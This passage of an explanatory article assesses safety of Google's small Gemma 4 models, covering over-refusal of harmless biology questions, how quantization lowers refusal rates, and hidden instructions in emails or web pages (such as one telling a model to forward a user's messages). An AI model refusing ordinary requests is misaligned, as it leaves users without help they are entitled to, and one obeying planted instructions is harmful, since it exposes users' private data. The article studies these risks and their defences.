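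These results conflict with Google's statement that unjustified refusals are rare, at least in biology. A student who asks E2B about bacteria might get no useful answer. The results also suggest that refusals depend heavily on details that a developer could easily get wrong.

The study's "standard" format uses a marker from earlier Gemma generations, while the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* gives a different one for Gemma 4. If the researchers used the old marker, neither condition shows how E2B behaves in a properly built app. An answer without a refusal isn't necessarily dangerous, and the result for short answers is also hard to interpret because a model that begins with a general remark may run out of tokens before it refuses.

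Refusals are difficult to count. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) compared the judgement of human readers with a common method that searches answers for typical refusal phrases. In the sample the readers checked, the search found only a third of the refusals to harmful requests. It missed some because the model used a curved apostrophe and others because the refusal came late in the answer. Across all answers, the search found 91% as many refusals as a corrected version did, so the size of the error depends on the model and the sample.

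#### Compression can change refusals

The same study tested how compressing a model to 4 bits affects its refusals, using 520 harmful requests and the corrected way of counting. The refusal rate of Gemma-3-1B, a small model from the previous generation, fell by 6.2 percentage points. Two other small models, SmolLM2-360M and SmolLM2-1.7B, also refused significantly less often.

The change in the average understates how many outcomes changed, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Compression changed Gemma-3-1B's outcome on 17.7% of the requests, or about 92. If the model refused about 32 fewer requests overall, it stopped refusing roughly 62 and began to refuse about 30 others. Rounding probably changes the outcome on requests where the original model was close to the line between refusing and complying.

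The Gemma-3-1B result is a reason to test compressed versions of E2B and E4B, but it can't show how they would perform, because Gemma-3-1B is smaller and older and the study compressed it after training. Google trained its compressed Gemma 4 models to tolerate rounding, which may preserve refusals better, though its mobile format for E2B also uses 2-bit weights. Developers should run safety tests on the exact file they plan to release, with the same prompt format and answer length as in the app.

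#### Instructions hidden in content

An attacker can also target a model's user by hiding instructions in something the model reads. For example, an email might contain an instruction to forward the user's other messages. The model receives the user's request and the email as one sequence of tokens, and it may follow the attacker's instruction. The same can happen with text in a web page or a photo.

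Running the model locally offers no protection here. A phone assistant may be especially exposed, because it can have access to messages, contacts and files. The danger is greatest when the model can read private data, take in text from strangers and send data out. An app can avoid this combination by removing one of the three abilities, for example by letting the model summarise emails but giving it no function for sending them.

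The safety categories that Google DeepMind lists for Gemma 4 concern harmful content, so good results there are little evidence of how the models handle hidden instructions. E2B scores poorly on tasks with several steps, and a model that often loses track of what the user asked could also lose track of whose instructions it should follow.

#### Filters and responsibility

AICore checks prompts and answers with safety filters, according to Google. Developers who run the open weights directly have no such filters unless they add them. Google still makes developers "solely responsible" for the safety of apps that use its shared model, and in the model card it tells those who use the open weights to add safeguards suited to their product.

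This division makes sense for risks that depend on the app. Google can't know whether someone will use E2B for recipes or for medical advice. But a small developer may not have the money or knowledge for proper safety tests, and would benefit from the detailed results that Google hasn't published.

### The debate over open weights

Once someone has downloaded the open weights of E2B or E4B, Google can't see how they use the model, block them, take the model back or replace it if it is faulty. By contrast, Google can replace a faulty model in AICore and Chrome, and a company that runs a model on a server can also block abusive users. The licence for the open versions doesn't forbid particular uses, though a ban would do little to stop criminals.

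People can also retrain a model to refuse less, and such copies circulate. Google counted more than 100,000 Gemma variants at the April launch. Most of these probably have ordinary purposes, such as better support for a particular language, but nobody could check them all. The original model's safety training therefore protects mainly against accidents and casual misuse, and does little against someone determined to remove it.

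Google argues that releasing the weights spreads the benefits of AI. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* says that the company shares models only when it is confident that the benefits "significantly outweigh foreseeable risks". The company also promises in the report to monitor how people use them. Google can track downloads and look at public variants, but it can't monitor a copy that runs offline on someone's phone.

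Defenders of small open models can add that E2B and E4B give attackers little they don't already have, and the benchmark results support this. Qwen3.5-4B, which anyone can also download, does much better than either on graduate-level science questions. Gemma 4 31B, which has the same licence as E2B and E4B, is far stronger still. On difficult command-line tasks, which are closer to what an automated attack on a computer would require, E2B and E4B nearly always fail, while 31B succeeds about a third of the time. Someone who wanted help with a technically demanding crime would therefore have little reason to choose E2B or E4B.

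This evidence is indirect, because general benchmarks don't measure how much a model helps with a dangerous task. Retraining can also make a small model much better in a narrow field. Google DeepMind did this for a legitimate purpose when it built its cell biology model, CellGemma, on E4B.

The argument is also weaker for harms that require little skill. Fraudulent and harassing messages don't require graduate-level science, and a model on a phone can write them cheaply, in many languages, without an account that anyone could block. But earlier small models could also write such messages, and sending them to many people still requires phone numbers, email accounts or social media profiles, which other companies can block.

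Judging a new model's risk by comparison with existing models has a weakness as a general rule. Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so the total risk can grow even if every step is small. For E2B and E4B, the step seems small, and withdrawing them now would achieve little while stronger models of similar size remain available. The same comparison would not justify releasing a small model that was clearly better at dangerous tasks than anything people could already download.
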